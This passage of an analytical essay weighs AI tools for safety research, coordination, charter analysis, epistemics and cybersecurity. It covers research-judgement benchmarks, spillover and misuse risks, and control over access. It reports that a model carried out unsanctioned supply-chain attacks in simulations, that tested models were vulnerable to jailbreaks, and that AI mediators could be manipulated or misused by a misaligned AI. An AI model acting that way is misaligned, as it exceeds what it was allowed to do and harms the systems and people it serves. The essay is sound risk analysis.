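The best opportunity for specialisation may be in the parts of research where results cannot be scored quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Choosing what to study seems even harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had judged better.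 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues put agreement among the researchers themselves at 77%, but the researchers, unlike the model, had discussed their disagreements before settling on a judgement.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, and reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that human researchers went on to pursue. An idea can be good without matching one of those, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success.

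These results fit the LessWrong commenter's view that AI gets good at whatever has a clear score and lags where people have to use judgement. They also point to something a safety project could add. But building stronger AI also takes good research judgement, and a LessWrong reader objected that TASTE was almost the same as a general benchmark for research judgement, which Anthropic could then train its models to do well on.

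One of the benchmark's authors answered that companies will build tests with checkable scores anyway, and that training on one hard-to-check task probably doesn't transfer very well to others, since models would otherwise already be much stronger. This is only moderately reassuring, because poor transfer so far may partly reflect how few such benchmarks existed, and the author conceded that transfer may increase. A large collection of them would also let developers look for training methods that improve judgement generally. Spillover may therefore be small for the first safety benchmark but grow considerably as more are built.

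On this evidence, a research ability that serves safety alone looks unlikely. People can still direct a general ability towards safety by controlling where it runs. A company can reserve computing time for safety experiments, and a safety team can keep its notes and specialised models to itself. This is closer to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice on allocating computing power than to their advice on datasets and benchmarks. It also leaves people less free to act alone, because the companies own most of the computing power.

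### Removing the dangerous part

Developers can also try to lower r directly by keeping dangerous material out of training. In an invented example, a company's current model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its next model would score 90%. The company removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the next model scores 80% instead.

Without the filter, the score would have risen by 60 points from one model to the next. With it, the score rises by 50, five-sixths as much. This result would mean that most of the new hacking skill didn't depend on the missing material. Much of it might come from better programming and reasoning, which the company wants to keep. The filter doubles the failure rate from 10% to 20%, which makes it look more effective, but a model that fails a fifth of the time is still a capable hacker, especially if it can try again.

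A real filter could do better or worse than this. Filtering might work better against a danger that depends on rare facts than against one that depends on general skill. A hacking score also wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at defending computers. This matters because a filter that weakened attack and defence equally wouldn't change which came first.

Still, comparing a model trained with the filter to one trained without it would come closer to measuring r than any correlation across models, because the developer changes the training and measures the effect on a dangerous ability. The makers of a protective tool, such as one for negotiation, could run the same kind of test by training one copy of a model on their data, leaving another copy unchanged, and testing both on negotiation, hacking and AI research. If negotiation improved a lot and the other two hardly changed, they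 would have good evidence that the training itself was narrow. They would still have to estimate the effect of publishing the data, because a company with a stronger model might gain more from it.

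## What if the tools themselves are misused?

A tool can be misused even if it has little spillover and no effect on timelines. "AI Tools for Existential Security" (Forethought, March 2025) covers this danger in three sentences. They mention the risk from small cliques and from tools for making binding commitments, which could start a race to extort people or lock humanity into choices it made too early.

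Someone who threatens a war unless a rival pays is usually bluffing, because the war would hurt them both. But if the threatener hands the decision to an AI system that nobody can switch off, the threat becomes believable and the rival has a reason to pay. A rival who has already committed just as firmly never to pay is a poor target, so everyone has a reason to commit first. Binding commitments can also preserve honest mistakes. Governments might build machines to enforce a treaty dividing up the resources of space, and only later realise that the division was foolish.

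By 2026 misuse had become a main theme. On 5 February, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) still listed one group of proposed tools as "Coordination tech". Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which covers those tools in detail, came out between then and late April. It calls the technology "dual use" and says it could help bad actors as much as good ones, or more. It also calls speeding up coordination technology in general "somewhat fraught", which is why "defense-favoured" was added to the name. It supports only carefully chosen versions that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers.

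### Treaties, cartels and coups

Forethought's 2026 design for automated negotiation adds a neutral AI mediator that learns what each party really wants and looks for a deal without revealing anyone's secrets. Two governments could discover that both would accept a pause in AI development without either having to admit it first.

Forethought warns that confidential tools could also enable price-setting, crime rings and coup plots, but doesn't explain how. They could do so by making it less dangerous to find accomplices. Suppose a colonel who wants to seize power needs five other officers, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the colonel if approached. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a mediator revealed the names only after all six officers had separately registered an interest, nobody would have to make the first approach, and most of the danger would disappear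 unless an informer pretended to be interested. The same mediator would help six frightened legislators who would each vote against an autocrat if they knew the others would too.

Confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor checks that a party is keeping an agreement and then deletes the data, has the same problem. It would be very useful for arms control, but it would also help a cartel check whether its members are secretly undercutting the agreed price, and deleting the data would leave regulators less evidence to seize.

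If the tools helped everyone equally, large groups might gain most, because a few conspirators can already coordinate by meeting in a room, which a million citizens can't do. *Epistemics and coordination it's complicated*, a largely sympathetic essay on LessWrong, warns that small groups may benefit first, because coordination tools work better with more computing power and the people who can afford it will collude before everyone else can organise.

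How much the tools favour conspirators probably depends on secrecy. A transparent tool can help large groups, which mostly lack an easy way to hear everyone's views, but conspirators mostly lack a safe way to trust one another, and for that they need a confidential tool. Unfortunately, governments negotiating over secret weapons or AI projects need confidential tools too. Forethought discusses this trade-off for a tool that would introduce people who have compatible wishes. If the data on those wishes is widely available, states and companies can use it for surveillance, but if it is completely private, criminals can use the tool to find one another. Forethought isn't sure how to solve this.

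People could also misuse these tools by manipulating the AI mediators and delegates. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this would let them influence a great many agreements, and that a misaligned AI could do the same. A co-author of the paper thought manipulation was the more urgent worry, because the tools could run on models too weak to scheme effectively. Users could also run older, cheaper models alongside the main ones and investigate any disagreement between them.

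### The example of charter tech

"Charter tech" is Forethought's name for tools that help people understand how governance rules will work in practice. A user gives the system a constitution or company charter. The system models who would hold power and what incentives they would have, searches for ways to abuse the rules, and suggests safer wording.

Suppose an association has 60 members. Its charter can be amended by two-thirds of the members present, a meeting needs only 15 people, and the chair can call one at a day's notice. An AI tool that checks charters would flag that ten people can rewrite the charter if only 15 attend. If the members learn this first, they can require 40 votes for any amendment, but a chair who learns it first can call a meeting for the next day and bring ten friends to vote for an amendment.

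Forethought recognises this danger, and mentions corporate capture and coups. It still thinks charter tech could be very beneficial if it is transparent and many people have it, partly because humanity may have to make many important governance decisions quickly if AI progress accelerates sharply.

Wide access doesn't help much, however, if people can't repair the weakness. In the example, the chair needs one day to exploit it, while the members may need months to arrange a proper vote. National constitutions are much harder to amend. Publishing a weakness in one could therefore help an ambitious president more than it helps the public, even though everyone learns of it on the same day.

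Charter tech looks safest when people are still drafting the rules, since they can fix a weakness before anyone has the power to exploit it. Forethought suggests starting with communities that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects, so that users can compare the tool's predictions with what happens. Such communities can also repair a bad rule quickly.

### Three replies

Forethought gives three reasons for thinking the misuse problem is serious but not insurmountable. The first is that the benefits are very large. People may need better coordination to get through the development of advanced AI safely, and they could use it to organise against the abuses. But a successful coup could do lasting damage, so large benefits don't by themselves show that the tools do more good than harm. People also can't organise against a plot they don't know about, which makes this reply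 weakest for confidential tools.

The second reason is that coordination tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them, probably with less thought for the risks. Careful people who get involved early can influence which versions exist, how seriously builders take the dangers and how soon the tools reach the wider public.

This is a good argument for steering the technology, but a weaker one for hurrying it. Careful people could write privacy standards, design public tests for collusion or advise competition regulators without making the tools arrive sooner. The one good argument for speed is uneven adoption. Forethought expects businesses and wealthy people to adopt the tools first, and diplomats and whole societies later. If cartels will have such tools in 2028 whatever anyone does, it is better for legislatures to have them in 2028 than in 2030. That is a reason to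 speed up the uses that the market neglects, but not the technology as a whole.

Finally, the authors think some applications are robustly good, such as transparent facilitation and widely deployed charter tech. Facilitation is the better example. An AI system interviews the members of a group, maps where they disagree and proposes next steps that they can accept or reject. It would be hard to use for a secret plot if everyone could see the process. Whoever designs it still has some influence. *Epistemics and coordination it's complicated* points out that choices such as proportional representation or first past the post already favour some outcomes. But this influence is a much smaller danger than a coup.

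The safest versions of these tools may not be the ones humanity most needs. Transparent facilitation could help a city plan its housing, but rival states would need confidentiality to verify an AI treaty that involves many secrets. Forethought admits that it isn't yet confident which versions are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. It also leaves open whether any version is robustly good, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that some seem to be.

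### Tools for knowing

A tool that changes what people believe can mislead them. This includes forecasting and fact-checking tools, which seem safer than negotiation tools because they give people knowledge instead of a way to conspire. How dangerous such a tool is depends on whether it is better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods.

Suppose a tool that traces claims back to their original evidence raises belief in true claims by 20 percentage points and in false ones by two. It mostly helps people who are telling the truth. A chatbot that tailors its rhetoric to each listener might raise belief in both by 20 points. (These figures are also invented.) A health ministry could use the chatbot to promote vaccination, but a propagandist could use it equally well to promote false claims. Tests of persuasive tools should therefore measure their effect on false claims as well as true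 ones.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, also from early 2026, describes two tools that look asymmetric: one that traces where claims come from and one that highlights persuasive but misleading language. Politicians would adapt by using subtler language, but the paper expects the net effect to be strongly positive, since provenance is hard to fake and removing crude rhetoric is already a gain. A propagandist could also revise drafts until the highlighter flags nothing, which would make the remaining manipulation harder to spot, so the tracing tool seems more promising.

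Even a tool that promotes only truths can serve an agenda. *Epistemics and coordination it's complicated* notes that politicians win elections partly by deciding what the election is about. A party with a good fact-finding system could flood the public with true stories about its opponent's failures. The essay also argues that people have good reason to distrust a seemingly faultless argument for a strange conclusion, because many groups have used convincing arguments to get their way.

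Another danger is trust lock-in, which Forethought describes in its piece on automating the development of epistemic tools. People adopt a tool because they trust it, and trust it more because others have adopted it. A mediocre or biased tool that arrives early could recommend itself, disparage its rivals and keep its position after better ones appear. Forethought is most worried about misinformation trackers, because a tool that people widely trust to identify falsehoods would have enormous influence.

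"AI Tools for Existential Security" recommends getting trustworthy tools into use early despite the risk of misuse. Some tool will have the advantage of being first, and it would be bad if everyone who worries about lock-in left that position to less careful builders. This is a better argument for speed than the claim that coordination tools are coming anyway, because here the order of arrival decides who holds the influence. But it assumes that the careful builder's tool deserves trust. A public track record can show this for forecasting tools. There may be no reliable test for tools that help with philosophy or long-term strategy, and a well-meaning team could lock in its own mistakes.

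To make lock-in less likely, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how tools work and measure how they behave. It also suggests that organisations without much computing power concentrate on evaluating other people's tools. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues against treating AI systems as superior sources at all, favouring many human intermediaries who can challenge one another. That would limit the damage from any one bad judge, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that makes AI fact-checking attractive.

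### Who gets the knowledge first?

Even a perfectly accurate tool is dangerous if only a few people have it. Forethought worries that whoever has the best epistemic tools could turn better information into money or political power, and use that to stay ahead. When AI becomes transformative, companies and governments will probably have the best access. Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, wanted to interest them in epistemic tools early because their decisions matter so much, but that could increase their advantage over everyone else.

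A reader raised the risk of misuse in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). The article warned that AI built into platforms and decision-making might manipulate people. The reader pointed out that a government with authoritarian tendencies wouldn't need to mislead anybody. If it had the tools first, it could use its superior strategic insight to plan a permanent seizure of power, and the public might never learn that the technology existed.

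Forethought's side agreed in reply that access matters as well as design. Another participant suggested that defenders with weaker tools might still keep up, because it is often easier to check whether a proposal concentrates power than to devise one that achieves a particular goal. For example, drafting a 900-page bill that quietly gives a president control of elections takes great skill, but a citizen's AI system could search the bill for changes to who appoints election officials.

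As the participant acknowledged, checking works only if proposals and activity are mostly visible and defenders know what to look for. A government could spread the change over six harmless-looking bills, or act by secret order. More computing power might also make misuse harder to block. The checking argument is therefore reassuring about legislation in an open democracy, but much less so about the reader's secret government programme.

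Rose Hadshar (2026) argues the opposite in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, which she calls a half-hour note. Control of information has historically played a large part in coups and in the decline of democracies. If everybody understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority. But Hadshar accepts that a sufficiently powerful executive could present the public with a fait accompli. Widely available knowledge tools therefore protect best against power grabs that need people's consent. The public may understand what is happening but be unable to stop it if the state already has overwhelming force.

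### Finding flaws in software

Security tools have the most obvious misuse problem, because both repairing a flaw and exploiting it start with finding it. Choosing to build AI tools for security therefore doesn't separate defensive uses from offensive ones.

Neither developers nor attackers have an automatic advantage. Developers can scan their own code before releasing it, which attackers usually can't do. But developers must then write a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left unpatched.

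The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 models and found rapid improvement in both offensive and defensive cyber tasks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in attack ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute considers these abilities a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

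The institute also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. Experts build the networks with a chain of weaknesses for the model to exploit. AISI notes that the networks lack active defenders and defensive software, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

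If attack ability comes mainly from general progress, a small team building a security tool probably adds little to it. This weakens the dual-use objection to such a team, but it also means attackers will keep getting stronger whether or not the team builds anything. The team may contribute most by helping owners fix flaws faster, for instance by writing and testing fixes automatically or persuading hospitals to install them.

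The model inside a defensive tool may itself be dangerous. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that gives such a model broad access to its systems has to guard against the model as well as thieves.

### Can control over access help?

When the same ability serves attack and defence, developers can still choose who gets it first. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model modified for security work, in a limited rollout to vetted experts (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). Separately, the UK's science department and National Cyber Security Centre are testing frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, because they can learn only a limited amount about real environments from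 tests in artificial ones (*When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026).

The number of serious flaws that users repair before attackers find them is a better measure of such programmes than the number of flaws defenders find, because a flaw remains dangerous until the owner repairs it. If a programme gives defenders a 90-day head start and a typical hospital takes 120 days to install a repair, the hospital is still exposed for 30 days. In that case, speeding up installation would do more good than improving the tool that finds flaws.

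The length of the head start depends largely on how far behind open-weight models are, since anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. In 2025 AISI found them six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. The gap was narrower in its later tests, which covered models up to February 2026, but AISI warned that open models might not match the more recent advances as quickly.

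A lead of a few months can be valuable. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models improved faster still. Even at the slower rate, a six-month lead would let defenders' models handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as attackers' models could. But the lead lasts only until comparable weights are public. After that, vetting users no longer helps, and the only remaining limit on what people can do is whatever the developer left out of training.

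Developers could also restrict what a tool does for its users. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests designing defences that work only when people use them for defence, so that a country with better bunkers isn't tempted to start more wars. A security company could apply this idea by scanning only code that customers can prove they own, and by giving them a repair but no working attack. This would stop some misuse, although a skilled attacker can often learn about a flaw by studying its repair. Users may also try to get round such limits. Every model in the institute's 2025 tests was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are techniques for overriding a model's safeguards.

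So controlling access to a tool can give defenders time to act before attackers have the same ability, which choosing a good application can't do. But it suits some tools much better than others. Security tools benefit from a period in which only trusted defenders have them. Charter tech and tools for public knowledge become more dangerous when access is restricted, because the trusted few might be the people the public needs protection from. A government that gets early access to a tool for finding security flaws can protect hospitals, but its spies can use the tool too. A government that gets the best forecasting and charter tools early could use them against its own citizens.
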